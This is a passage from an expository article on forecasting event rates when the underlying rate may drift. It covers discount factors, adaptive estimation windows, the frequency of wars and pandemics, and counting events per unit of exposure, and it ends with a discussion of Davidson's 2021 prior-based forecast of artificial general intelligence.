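Nearly all of each total comes from the unpredictability of single years, which no discount factor can reduce. The expected gap between λ = 1 and λ = 0.95 is about 0.1 if the rate was constant and 0.2 if it jumped, and its standard deviation is roughly twice as large in both cases. The worse discount factor would therefore often score better, even though the rate tripled in one case and stayed constant in the other.

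The discount factor with the best past score also tends to do worse in future than that score suggests. For a fairer estimate, the forecaster can repeat the choice for each past year, using only the scores available at the time, and then score the resulting forecasts. Choosing one discount factor for several similar series also helps, because luck in one series partly cancels luck in another.

### Lengthening the window until old cases disagree

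In another approach, the forecaster starts with the most recent cases and adds older ones as long as they differ from the recent ones by no more than chance would explain. Any drift error these older cases add is probably no larger than the sampling error they remove.

One could compare the frequency in longer windows of the hundred-year record with the 30% frequency in the latest 20 years. The longer windows include those 20 years, so the standard errors in the table allow for the overlap.

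| Window | Estimate | Difference from the 20-year window | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 20% | 10 points | 1.63 |
| 80 years | 15% | 15 points | 1.83 |
| 100 years | 14% | 16 points | 1.85 |

A forecaster who uses the usual 5% threshold, which tolerates differences of up to 1.96 standard errors, keeps the whole record and forecasts 14%. With the 10% threshold of 1.64, the 40-year window only just passes and the forecast is 20%. Adaptive windows therefore require the forecaster to choose a threshold instead of λ, and in a short record that choice can matter just as much.

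In 2023 Alessio Mazzetto and Eli Upfal published an adaptive method with a mathematical guarantee. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) describes the result and extends it to outcomes with any number of categories. The extended algorithm doubles the window at each step and compares the new estimate with those from shorter windows. It stops when the new estimate differs from a shorter window's by more than the longer window's allowance for noise plus three times the shorter window's. This rule allows larger differences than either threshold in the example, so the algorithm would not stop early. It would reach 64 years, the longest window possible by doubling within a hundred years, and forecast about 16%.

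For a yes-or-no event, the 2023 guarantee is that, with probability at least 99%, the error is at most a constant times

the smallest value, over all window lengths r, of √(2/r) + √(ln ln r / r) + Δᵣ

Δᵣ is the largest difference between the current rate and the rate in any of the last r years. The first term is sampling error, and the middle term is the extra error from not knowing the drift in advance. This extra error is small, because ln ln r is only about 1.5 for a hundred years and 2.2 for ten thousand. Mazzetto and Upfal also proved that in the worst case, no method can improve on the sum of the other two terms by more than a constant factor.

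The guarantee ensures that the forecaster does nearly as well as someone who knew the best window, but even the best window may still give a poor estimate. Mazzetto points out that nobody can estimate the drift error from the data with only one observation per year. If the rate can move by up to Δ each year, the error is proportional to the cube root of Δ and does not shrink to zero however long the record is. Halving the speed of drift reduces the error by only about a fifth. The guarantee also applies only to the current rate, so it does not cover a change next year.

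Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, choose the window by estimating the forecast error of each length. They first test whether the parameters of the forecasting model have changed, and use the full record if they find no sign of change. Otherwise they estimate the current parameters by fitting a trend to a fairly long recent stretch, then choose the window whose forecast is closest to the one those estimates give. In forecasts of American output growth and inflation, this tended to beat conventional window lengths, especially for output growth, where the parameters changed more. For a short yes-or-no record, the fitted trend would usually be too noisy to compare windows against.

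Inoue and colleagues also prove that under smooth change, the best window grows as the two-thirds power of the record's length. If the same total change is spread over a record eight times as long, the best window is about four times as long. The cube-root formula for a steady trend gives the same result, because the slope is then one-eighth as steep.

### Adaptive windows in financial risk forecasts

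Chengpiao Huang and Kaizheng Wang turned the idea behind adaptive windows into a general rule, the stability principle, which is to prefer the statistically more stable estimate unless it is significantly worse. The more stable estimate normally comes from the longer window. To check whether it is worse, the forecaster measures how much more error it makes on the data in each shorter window than that window's own estimate does. The forecaster then uses the longest window that passes every comparison. For a simple average scored by squared error, the extra error is the squared difference between the two averages.

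Huang and Wang's method compares the extra error with a threshold from a fixed formula. Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, calculate the threshold from the data instead. They draw random samples, with replacement, from the cases in the shorter window and make a new estimate from each sample. The errors of these estimates show how much extra error chance alone can produce, and they set the threshold at the 90th percentile of these errors. Where neighbouring observations are related, as in financial markets, they draw blocks of consecutive days rather than single cases.

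Li and colleagues tested both methods on daily losses of the S&P 500 share index, forecasting two measures of risk from December 2006 to October 2025. Value-at-Risk is a loss that only a small share of days should exceed, and Expected Shortfall is the average loss on those worst days. The table shows the average score for the two forecasts together, with lower scores being better.

| Period | Li and colleagues' threshold | Huang and Wang's threshold | 250 days | 750 days | Full record |
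|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2025 | 2.26 | 2.31 | 2.36 | 2.42 | 2.44 |
| 2008 financial crisis | 3.25 | 3.19 | 3.66 | 4.04 | 4.18 |
| Covid-19 | 4.05 | 3.88 | 4.18 | 4.22 | 4.14 |
| 2025 tariffs | 2.31 | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.30 | 2.33 |

Over the whole period, the new method scored 4% lower than the best fixed window and 7% lower than the full record. Huang and Wang's threshold did better in the two largest crises, though Li and colleagues think its sharp jumps in estimated risk were overreactions to passing shocks. In the 2025 tariff episode, a fixed 750-day window was narrowly the best. The markets had been turbulent before, so a long window already included some relevant cases.

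In the simulations, the better method also depended on the pattern of drift. When the average jumped once, the new method's total excess error in forecasting Value-at-Risk was 5.0, compared with 7.8 for a window of 250 observations and 35.4 for the full record. When the average followed a random walk, the 250-observation window was slightly better, with an error of 4.9 compared with 5.4 for the new method.

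Li and colleagues prove that after a single lasting break, their method becomes almost certain to reject windows that reach too far back, if enough data accumulate after the break. A single comparison has a false-alarm rate of about 10% in large samples, but they don't know the rate for the whole procedure, which makes many overlapping comparisons. These results are more reassuring for someone with thousands of trading days than for someone with twenty yearly observations since a possible break.

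### How much recent scores should count

Adding up scores over a whole record gives old and new forecasts equal weight. In the hundred-year example with a jump, no discounting scores better by about 0.05 on average over years 21 to 80, and λ = 0.95 scores better by about 0.23 over the last 20 years. If the early period had been several times longer, it would have outweighed the evidence from after the jump. This raises the question of whether to discount old scores as well as old cases.

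In *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, Baranovski (2026) studies this question for the choice between prediction models, not between discount factors. In each test, the forecaster fits the competing models to five consecutive periods and scores them on the next one. The forecaster then combines the scores from all past tests to choose a model for the coming period. Baranovski compares three ways of combining them: weighting all tests equally, halving a test's weight for every five periods of age, and using only the latest test.

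One application uses American earnings from 1975 to 2025. Each of five models predicts a full-time worker's hourly pay from one characteristic (education, sex, age, race and Hispanic origin, or marital status). Sex was the best predictor through 1982, and education has been since. With samples of 2,000 workers a year, equal weights took until 1990 to switch to education, and the half-life rule took until 1988. Using only the latest test led to the earliest switch, and lost accuracy mainly in 1983, when every available test predated the change.

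The delay did little harm. In 1987, the worst year, equal weighting raised the expected squared error by about 4%. With 100 or fewer workers a year, relying on the latest test was a bigger mistake, because a single year's scores were too noisy to rank the models. Relying on the latest test produced three to four times as much excess error as the half-life rule.

The other application predicts the arrival delays of American domestic flights each month from 2010 to 2025, using departure hour, airline, origin, destination or day of the week. Departure hour was the best predictor in 137 of 186 months. Other predictors overtook it 21 times, but in 18 of those cases the lead lasted only one or two months. A forecaster who relied on the latest month therefore kept switching to a model shortly before it stopped being the best.

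With 250 or more flights a month, equal weights did best and the latest test alone did worst. The half-life rule had 2.4 times the excess error of the best weights at 250 flights, but nearly matched them at 2,000 or more. With 100 or fewer flights a month, all three did far worse, because five months of data was too little to fit the more detailed models.

The half-life rule was never the worst of the three in either application, which makes it a reasonable default for someone who doesn't know whether changes will last. But Baranovski picked the flight data to test short-lived changes, and moved the start of the earnings comparison from 1990 to 1981 after finding that the best predictor changed in 1983. The two cases show what can happen under each kind of change, but they don't show how common each kind is.

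How to choose the scores' half-life from the data remains an open problem. Baranovski suggests comparing a limited list of values by how well each would have done in the past, with an allowance for values that do best by luck. This allowance depends on the logarithm of the list's length. In a bound like Baranovski's, extending the list from 5 candidates to 50 raises the allowance by a little under a fifth. That increase is modest, but noise can be a serious problem even with two candidates, as the hundred-year example shows.

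### Averaging instead of choosing

A forecaster who can't tell which window is best can average the forecasts from many. Pesaran and Pick (2011), in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, take a simple average over windows that range from a chosen minimum to the whole record. Older cases appear in fewer of the windows, so their combined weight falls smoothly with age.

Averaging the estimates from all windows between 10 and 100 years avoids having to decide where the record should begin. For the hundred-year record, the average is 19%, and a fifty-year-old case gets 29% of the newest case's weight. If the rate jumped, the typical error is 11.9 points, barely more than for a 40-year window. If the rate was constant, the error is 4.5 points, compared with 5.5 for the 40-year window.

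Pesaran and Pick calculate the gain from averaging for 100 observations with a break ten observations before the end. Compared with using the full record, averaging across windows of 5 to 100 observations reduced the expected squared error by 31% of the noise variance when the break size d was 1, and increased the error by less than 1% when there was no break. In simulations, averaging also beat the common practice of estimating the break's date and dropping all earlier observations, except when d was 1, the largest break they tried.

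They then forecast weekly returns on futures for 20 share indices, using data up to November 2008. Averaging over windows within the latest three years gave a typical error 3.2% lower than using only the data after an estimated break, and the difference was statistically significant for 8 of the 20 indices. But the error was only 0.2% lower than with the full record, and the difference was not significant for any index. Weekly returns are so noisy that the choice of weights makes little difference unless the forecaster discards most of the data.

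Averaging also works with discount factors, and it changes the shape of the weights. Suppose a forecaster thinks λ = 0.99 and λ = 0.8 are equally plausible and averages the two resulting forecasts. In a long record, the newest case gets 10.5% of the total weight, the same as under a single λ of 0.895. The table shows older cases' weights as a share of the newest case's weight.

| Age of case (years) | Average of λ = 0.99 and λ = 0.8 | Single λ of 0.895 |
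|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5% | 33.0% |
| 20 | 5.0% | 10.9% |
| 30 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 50 | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 0.002% |

The average discounts cases quickly at first and then very slowly. After about thirty years, the weight from λ = 0.8 is negligible, so nearly all the remaining weight comes from λ = 0.99, which declines by only 1% a year. Uncertainty about the discount rate is therefore a reason to keep old cases. Each counts for little individually, but together those more than fifty years old have about 30% of the total weight, compared with 0.3% under the single λ.

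The weight of the tail depends on how plausible slow discounting is. If λ = 0.8 came to lead by 3 points in log score, its probability would rise to 95% and the tail's weight would fall to about 3%. With the small gaps typical of a short record, most of the tail would remain. Pesaran and Pick also find that exponential forgetting is more sensitive to the choice of λ than averaging over windows is to the minimum window length, which is another reason not to rely on one discount factor.

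### Changes that don't affect the forecast

Data can change without giving a reason to discount older cases. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, separate changes in the data from changes in the best prediction. In one of their simulations, the average of a series stays at zero while its variance rises from 0.12 to more than 2.7 over 200 periods. The best prediction is zero throughout, so the old observations cause no drift error, even though a general measure of how much the data have changed keeps growing and would suggest dropping them.

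The variance of a count can change while its average stays the same, unlike the variance of a single yes-or-no event, which depends entirely on the event's rate. Bank failures, for example, might come in larger clusters than before without becoming more frequent on average, and old years would then still be a fair guide to the average number. But Value-at-Risk depends on how widely losses vary, so a risk manager would need to discount old data that someone forecasting the average loss could keep.

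A change in the mix of cases does not always require discounting either. Suppose a football team always averages 1.6 goals per match at home and 1 away, but plays a growing share of its matches at home. Its overall scoring rate rises, although its home and away rates stay the same. A forecaster who estimates home and away matches separately can give every old match full weight, but one who uses a single overall rate has to discount. In Brock and Nagler's version, the relationship between the outcome and its predictors stays constant while the predictors' distribution changes, and equal weights on the full history again cause no drift error. This holds only if the model includes the characteristics that matter.

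Even when the best prediction does move, a small movement has less effect than general measures of change suggest, because the squared error grows with the square of the movement. Brock and Nagler compare the memory that each measure of drift implies. If the best prediction moves steadily by 0.01 per period, then, ignoring constant factors, a general measure of change implies a memory of about 10 periods, while the movement of the prediction itself implies about 22.

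The stability principle partly avoids this problem because it compares the errors of two estimates instead of testing for any change in the data. But it still needs a threshold, and Brock and Nagler note that every method of choosing weights from data needs a further assumption about the period it is forecasting, such as that the near future will resemble the recent past.

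## Rare events, where the record cannot show whether the rate has changed

Large wars, severe pandemics and transformative technologies are so rare that the record gives almost no basis for choosing a discount factor. Suppose an event happened once in the first 50 years of a century and twice in the last 50. The observed frequency doubled, from 2% to 4% a year, but three events can easily split that way by chance even if the underlying rate is constant.

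If the rate never changed, each event was equally likely to fall in either half of the record. With three events, the chance of one in the first half and two in the second is 3 × ½ × (½)², or 37.5%. If the rate doubled at the midpoint, each event had a two-thirds chance of falling in the second half, and the chance of the same split is 3 × ⅓ × (⅔)², or 44.4%. The ratio of 44.4% to 37.5%, called the likelihood ratio, is about 1.2. A forecaster who started with even odds that the rate had doubled would now put the probability at 54%.

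No other change at the midpoint fits these counts better than a doubling, but many fit almost as well.

| Change in the rate at year 50 | Chance of the one–two split | Likelihood ratio against no change |
|---|---|---|
| Halved | 22.2% | 0.59 |
| None | 37.5% | 1.00 |
| Doubled | 44.4% | 1.19 |
| Rose fivefold | 34.7% | 0.93 |
| Rose tenfold | 22.5% | 0.60 |

It would take about 41 events, split in the same proportion, to favour a doubling by 10 to 1. Waiting for more data doesn't help much. If one discount factor implies a rate of 3% a year and another implies 4%, and the true rate is 4%, it would take about 1,500 years on average for the odds in favour of the second to go from 1:1 to 10:1.

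Heavy discounting makes the forecast depend on the date of a single event. If the three events happened in years 25, 65 and 90, exponential forgetting with λ = 0.95 gives an estimate of 4.0%. If the last one had happened in year 70 instead, the estimate would be 2.0%. The forecaster has to choose the discount factor by judging what causes the event and how quickly those causes could have changed.

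### Coal-mining explosions in Britain

A change in rate is easier to detect when there are many events, as in the coal mining record that Adams and MacKay used. *Data on UK coal mining disasters* (R Documentation) lists 191 explosions that each killed at least ten people. According to the yearly counts in *Gibbs sampler* (Lopes, 2014), 125 of them happened in the 40 years to 1890 and 66 in the next 72 years, so the average fell from 3.1 a year to 0.9.

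The counts are about 10¹⁵ times as likely if the rate fell by that much at the end of 1890 as they are if it stayed constant. Allowing for the hundred or so possible dates of the fall reduces the ratio to about 10¹³. With only three such explosions in Britain, two before the end of 1890 and one after, the ratio would have been 1.8.

The change would also have become clear within a few years. There were six explosions from 1891 to 1895, a count about 40 times as likely under the new average as under the old one. A forecaster at the time would not have known the new average in advance, but would still have had good evidence of a fall.

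With this many events, statisticians can even study how the rate changed. Loader's *A Log-Linear Model for a Poisson Process Change Point* (1992) uses the mining data to illustrate tests of whether a model needs a sudden change, a gradual one or both. The counts don't identify the cause, but Lancaster University's *Yearly Coal Mining Disasters* suggests that safety laws may have contributed, including one that introduced rules on ventilation and the storage of explosives.

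### Large wars since 1945

Many scholars have argued that the "long peace" since the Second World War shows a lasting decline in war. Similar claims have been wrong before. *Forecasting* (2020) quotes a nineteenth-century writer who thought wars were clearly becoming less frequent because his country had just had nearly forty years of peace, but that peace had already ended by the time he wrote.

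*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) presents a test of the long peace that Clauset first published in 2018. The test uses 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, from the Correlates of War database. Clauset defines large wars as the top quarter by size, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and 5 from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

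To find out how unusual this is, Clauset simulated histories that kept the start dates of the 95 wars but gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole record. The chance that a war becomes large therefore never changes in these histories. About 62% of them contained a period of at least 64 years with no more than five large wars, and 11% contained a run of large wars at least as violent as the ten from 1914 to 1939.

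The 62% refers to a quiet period anywhere in the record. A forecaster who had specified 1940 in advance would instead ask how often 5 or fewer of 24 large wars would fall in the last 64 of 181 years. If large wars arrive independently at a constant rate, this would happen about 10% of the time. The observed split is 3.3 times as likely under the best-fitting change in 1940 as under a constant rate. But scholars proposed a turning point around 1940 only after noticing the peace that followed, so the evidence for a change is weaker than these figures suggest.

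Clauset also extended the simulations into the future. If large wars continue at the post-war pace, the pattern will take about another hundred years to become statistically distinguishable from an unchanged rate. Even with no large wars after 2003, this would happen only a few decades sooner. University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018) quotes a range of 100 to 140 years from the original paper. In Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, Clauset says that a model with information about who fought, where and why might need less time.

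The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion using a longer record. According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, he counted an average of two systemic wars per century over the past five centuries, or a 2% chance each year. At that rate, a 70-year stretch without one would happen by chance about 24% of the time. The probability would fall to 5% after 150 years without one.

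Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, argue that war probably did decline after 1950, but that the decline does not show up in the usual database, Correlates of War. That database includes nineteenth-century conflicts only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states, so it has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. The paper uses Project Mars, a newer database of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, which has no such requirement. In Project Mars, wars were nearly twice as frequent in the nineteenth century as after 1950, whereas in Correlates of War they were half as frequent.

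Project Mars lists 203 wars in the 151 years to 1950 and 49 in the next 61 years, so the average fell from 1.34 a year to 0.80. If the earlier rate had continued, the chance of 49 or fewer would be less than 1 in 10,000. For wars above the median size, the chance of a count as low as the one recorded is about 3%. For the largest quarter of wars, Spagat and colleagues find no good evidence of a decline in frequency unless they measure deaths relative to world population.

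They also calculate that, for wars above the median size, their test would miss a 30% fall in frequency more than half the time, and that it would do worse for larger wars. Finding no change among large wars is therefore weak evidence that none occurred. Clauset also accepts that the rate may have changed, though not dramatically.

Studies that search for a change in the size of wars disagree about its date. In a reanalysis of Clauset's 95 wars for the University of Oslo, Nils Lid Hjort found the clearest change in 1965. If the distribution had not changed, a difference that large between two periods would arise only 0.7% of the time, but this figure doesn't allow for the search for the best date. A more general check, not tied to any particular date, could not rule out an unchanging distribution. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) later modelled wars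 of all sizes and found that 1950 was the most likely date. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) found changes around 1910 and 1950, and also around the 1830s and 1994.

Small wars can provide evidence about large ones. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, find that escalation is fundamental to making wars large, and that wars between states carry a persistent risk of further escalation. If the chance of escalation has stayed the same, a 40% fall in the number of wars should mean about 40% fewer large ones. However, a constant chance of escalation is an assumption about causes, and there is some evidence against it. In the Project Mars data, the typical war after 1950 killed more soldiers than the typical war before, although it killed a smaller share of the world's population.

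The choice between the full record and the post-war record matters less for a forecast than the debate might suggest. Clauset's full record implies a 73% chance of at least one large war in a given ten-year period, and the post-war record implies 54%. A forecaster who can't decide between them should report both figures.

### Epidemics over four centuries

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, estimate how often a pandemic as intense as the 1918 influenza should occur. They measure intensity as deaths per year relative to world population. Their record has 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, with known death tolls for 182.

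They estimate the frequency of epidemics separately for each 20-year period, because the yearly number varied ninefold. They fit one curve to the intensities in the whole record, because the distribution of intensities appears to have been stable over the centuries. The curve implies that about one epidemic in 285 is as intense as that of 1918. Multiplying this share by the frequency of epidemics in a given period gives the yearly chance of such a pandemic. A forecaster can therefore discount old cases heavily when estimating how often an event happens, and still give them full weight when estimating how severe it can be.

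The next table shows Marani and colleagues' average intervals between pandemics of at least that intensity. The last column converts each interval into the chance of such a pandemic in the next fifty years.

| Assumption | Average interval | Chance in fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of epidemics as in 2000–2019 | 400 years | 12% |
| Conventional model with a constant rate | 235 years | 19% |
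| New diseases emerge three times as often as now | 127 years | 33% |
| Frequency of epidemics as around 1918 | 91 years | 42% |

The 95% interval around the 400-year figure is 332 to 489 years, which is much too narrow for a forecast. It allows for errors in the historical death tolls, but not for chance variation in the number of recent epidemics. The figures imply only about 14 epidemics from 2000 to 2019, and a count of 14 has a standard error of more than a quarter of its value. The interval also doesn't allow for diseases emerging more often. Marani and colleagues think the rate of emergence could plausibly triple over the coming decades because environmental change is increasing the spread of diseases from animals to people.

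Changes in monitoring and reporting may explain part of the historical variation, though Marani and colleagues think these changes mainly affected the early centuries. They leave out epidemics that ended because of vaccines or effective treatments, and when fitting the intensity curve they leave out all epidemics after 1945. The results therefore describe how intense an epidemic could become without modern medicine, and a forecast of actual deaths would have to account for medicine's effects.

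### Old extremes and stressed periods

The strongest reason to keep old cases is that a short recent record usually contains no extremes. An event that happens once a century on average is missing from 82% of 20-year records, but from only 37% of 100-year records. A forecaster who relies on the last 20 years will usually underestimate the probability of such an event and have no evidence of how severe it could be.

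Banks had this problem before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. They set aside capital against trading losses using Value-at-Risk, typically the loss they expected to exceed on only 1% of days. In a year of about 250 trading days, the two or three worst days largely determine this figure. In a calm year, even those days are mild, so the figure is low. *The Essentials of Risk Management* describes large trading losses during the crisis whose risk the banks' models had not captured.

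The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, responded in its *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2010) by requiring banks to calculate a second, "stressed" Value-at-Risk from a one-year period of significant losses, alongside the one based on the most recent year. The Committee also wanted to make capital requirements less procyclical, so that they would be less prone to fall in good times and rise in a crisis, when banks can least afford the increase. A later revision replaced Value-at-Risk with Expected Shortfall, again measured under stress, according to FindKnowDo's *Basel Committee Tightens Capital Requirements for Market Risk*.

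Giving old data equal weight did badly in Li and colleagues' tests on the 2008 crisis. It would not have solved the problem, because many calm years would have diluted the few turbulent ones. The stressed calculation avoids this by keeping the bad year separate. It estimates how much a bank could lose if similar conditions returned, but a forecaster still needs a base rate to estimate how likely that is.

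Critics of this approach can reply that old extremes may come from conditions that no longer exist, as was the case with malaria in western Provence. *Analysis of the causes of spawning of large-scale, severe malarial epidemics* finds that severe epidemics struck large areas until 1776, and that later ones were rarer, more localised and generally mild for the local population. Someone still planning for the old epidemics in 1850 would have greatly overestimated the danger.

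But this would have been hard to know soon after 1776. If severe epidemics had come once a decade on average, thirty years without one would still happen by chance about 4% of the time. Knowing the cause would have helped only if the cause was unlikely to return. The study finds that heavy December rain favoured epidemics and that December rainfall dropped sharply just before 1776, which may partly explain the break. Rainfall can rise again, so a forecaster in the 1780s who had only this explanation should still have treated severe epidemics as a real possibility.

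British mining shows the opposite mistake, which is to rule out an old extreme only because events have become less frequent. Explosions were more than three times as frequent before 1891 as afterwards, so a forecaster in 1912 could have argued that the worst ones were in the past. In 1913, an explosion at Senghenydd in South Wales killed 436 miners. Visit Heritage's *Mining disasters* calls it the worst disaster in British coal-mining history. Explosions had become less common, but gas and coal dust could still cause a very large one. To rule out an old extreme, a forecaster also needs evidence that whatever made it possible has gone.

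### A forecast with slow and fast drift

When the record can't show how fast a rate drifts, the forecaster can state a range of plausible speeds and show what each implies. If the rate typically changes by a fraction s of its value each year, randomly up or down, it typically changes by a factor of about e^(s√50) over 50 years. That factor is about 1.15 for a yearly change of 2%, 2 for 10%, and 4 for 20%.

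Better-documented events can help with choosing s. Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) quotes a book by Braumoeller, who reports that the median rate at which conflicts began, leaving aside the World Wars, quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War. In a random-walk model, a change of that size over about 175 years suggests a typical step of 10% a year. The fall in mining explosions suggests about 16%. Both figures are probably higher than average, because researchers tend to study rates that have changed noticeably.

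The next step is to convert s into a half-life. If an event happens μ times a year on average, the yearly count has a standard deviation of about √μ, and the rate's typical step is sμ. The drift-to-noise ratio is therefore s√μ, which gives

half-life ≈ 0.69 / (s√μ)

The half-life is longer for rarer events. Even a step of 10% implies a half-life of 40 years when the event's rate is 3% a year, compared with about 13 years when the rate is 30%. Heavy discounting is therefore hardest to justify for rare events, unless there is independent evidence of a break in the rate.

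The table applies these half-lives to the record with events in years 25, 65 and 90. It uses the discounted gamma update for Poisson counts, starting from A = B = 0. The last column does not account for further drift during the ten years.

| Typical yearly step | Half-life | Estimated rate | 90% interval for the current rate | Chance of an event within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No discounting | 3.0% | 0.8% to 6.3% | 25% |
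| 2% | 200 years | 3.1% | 0.7% to 6.8% | 25% |
| 10% | 40 years | 3.5% | 0.5% to 8.7% | 27% |
| 20% | 20 years | 3.8% | 0.2% to 11% | 28% |

Here, assuming faster drift hardly changes the forecast for the next ten years, but it nearly doubles the width of the interval. A forecaster who thinks steps of 2% and 20% are both plausible could report a rate of 3% to 4% a year, with an interval from 0.2% to 11%. Anyone who needs a single figure can average the forecasts, as is done with uncertain discount factors.

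The estimates agree partly because of when the events happened. If the events had come in years 25, 90 and 95, the estimate would be 3.2% with a 2% step and 5.7% with a 20% step, and the forecaster should report that disagreement too. For a forecast fifty years ahead, the interval should be wider still, because with a 10% step the rate would typically double or halve by then.

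## Counting cases per unit of activity instead of per year

Three events are too few to show whether their rate has changed, but there are often much better records of the activity that could have produced them. If that activity, called the exposure, has grown, events can become more frequent while the risk per unit of activity stays the same. In that case, a forecaster can count cases per unit of exposure and use the whole record without discounting older cases.

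Suppose a country's airlines made 1 million flights a year for thirty years and had two accidents a year. Traffic then doubled, and the next ten years had four accidents each. The rate per flight stayed at two per million throughout, so all 100 accidents are equally good evidence of it. Someone counting by year would see a doubled rate and want to discount the first thirty years. Using all the accidents gives a standard error of 10% of the estimate, compared with 16% for the 40 accidents in the last ten years. Counting per flight also changes the forecast. If airlines plan 3 million flights next year, the rate per flight implies six accidents, while the average of the last ten years implies four.

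Some increases remain after adjusting for traffic. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, counted 95 accidents on scheduled commercial flights in 2024, up 44% from 66 in 2023. The number of flights grew by only about 5%, so accidents per million departures still rose by 37%, from 1.87 to 2.56. Chance could also explain the rise. If the risk per flight had stayed the same, two such years would differ by at least this much about 6% of the time.

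Over several decades, the rate per flight also changes as aircraft and procedures become safer. A forecaster can allow for this by discounting both accidents and flights in the gamma update for Poisson counts:

A ← λA + accidents

B ← λB + flights

The estimate A/B is then a rate per flight. Because the exposure accounts for growth in traffic, λ only has to adjust for changes in safety, so it can usually be closer to 1 than it would be with yearly counts.

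The unit of exposure has to match how events arise. Most airline accidents happen near take-off or landing, so a long flight is not much riskier than a short one. If flights became longer, accidents per kilometre would fall even though each flight was about as risky as before.

### A clock that runs on exposure

In a Poisson process, events arrive independently, and the expected number in a period depends on the rate. If each unit of exposure produces c events on average, a year with e units has an expected ce events, so the yearly rate changes whenever e does. Measuring time in units of exposure instead of years keeps the rate constant at c, because a year with more exposure counts as proportionally more time. The gaps between events, measured in exposure, are independent of each other and average 1/c.

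The hundred-year record had 8 events in the first 80 years and 6 in the last 20. If exposure was one unit a year in the first period and three units a year in the second, the periods contain 80 and 60 units of exposure. Both then have 0.1 events per unit, so the increase in exposure accounts for the rise in the yearly rate from 10% to 30%. At the recent level of exposure, the forecast for next year is still 0.3 events, but its standard error is 0.08 instead of the 0.12 that the last 20 years alone would give. If exposure returned to one unit a year, the forecast would fall to 0.1 immediately, whereas a forecast based on a 20-year window would take 20 years to adjust fully.

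To check whether the rate per unit is constant, the forecaster can divide the exposure accumulated before each event by the total exposure. If the rate is constant, these fractions should be scattered evenly between 0 and 1, and the average of k of them should be close to 0.5, with a standard error of 1/√(12k). A higher average suggests that the rate has risen. A constant rate also means that about 37% of the gaps between events, measured in exposure, should be longer than the average gap.

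If the events are spread evenly within each period, the hundred-year record has an average position of 0.61 in calendar time and 0.50 in exposure. But the standard error for 14 events is 0.08, so the calendar-time average is within 1.5 standard errors of 0.5. The check therefore rules out neither a constant rate per year nor a constant rate per unit. Someone who tries enough measures of activity will also eventually find one that makes the rate look constant in any record, so the forecaster needs separate evidence that exposure tripled and that it causes the events.

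The number of events also may not be proportional to the amount of activity. Doubling the traffic at a junction may more than double the collisions, because each car meets more cars. Doubling the amount of research will probably yield less than twice as many discoveries, because the easiest ones tend to come first. In such cases, the forecaster has to measure activity in units that have a constant chance of producing the event.

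### Davidson's 2021 forecast of AGI

In March 2021 Davidson published a forecast that counts research effort in this way. It uses data to the end of 2020 to estimate the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036. AGI is defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

The forecast treats research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The trial definition is the amount of activity that counts as one trial, such as a calendar year of research. The start date is when the count of failures begins. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success that seemed reasonable before any trial had taken place.

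Davidson also has to choose how firmly to hold that initial belief. The main version uses one virtual success, which together with a first-trial probability of 1/N implies N − 1 virtual failures. After n real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(N + n). The chance that the next m trials all fail is a product in which nearly everything cancels:

(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … = (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + m)

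The chance of at least one success is therefore

m / (N − 1 + n + m)

Counting from 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI, there were 64 failures by the end of 2020, with 16 years left until the end of 2036. With N = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. Laplace's rule, which is the case N = 2, gives 20%. If AGI has still not arrived by the end of 2026, the calculation with N = 300 gives 10/379, or 2.6%, mainly because fewer years remain.

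Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the forecast, mistakenly gives the first-trial probability as 4%. That figure would put the chance by 2036 at about 15%.

### Weighting the years before 1956

One could argue that people have tried to automate their work since the first societies, so the count should begin around 5000 BC. Giving every year since then equal weight adds almost 7,000 failures and cuts the forecast to 0.22%. With so many failures, the first-trial probability hardly affects the forecast.

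Davidson considers it misleading to count every year equally, because technological progress is much faster today than in ancient times, when a year offered much less chance of success. Davidson instead weights each year by an estimate of its technological progress, trying three measures: world population, the percentage growth of the world economy, and the percentage growth of French income per head. Each measure is scaled so that the average year from 1956 to 2020 counts as one trial.

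By these measures, the years from 5000 BC to 1956 amount to 168, 220 and 139 trials respectively. An average early year therefore counts for 2 to 3% of a modern one. The table shows the resulting chance of AGI by 2036.

| First-trial probability | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Since 5000 BC, by population | Since 5000 BC, by economic growth | Since 5000 BC, by French income | Since 5000 BC, equal years |
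|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 0.22% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 3.1% | 0.22% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.20% |

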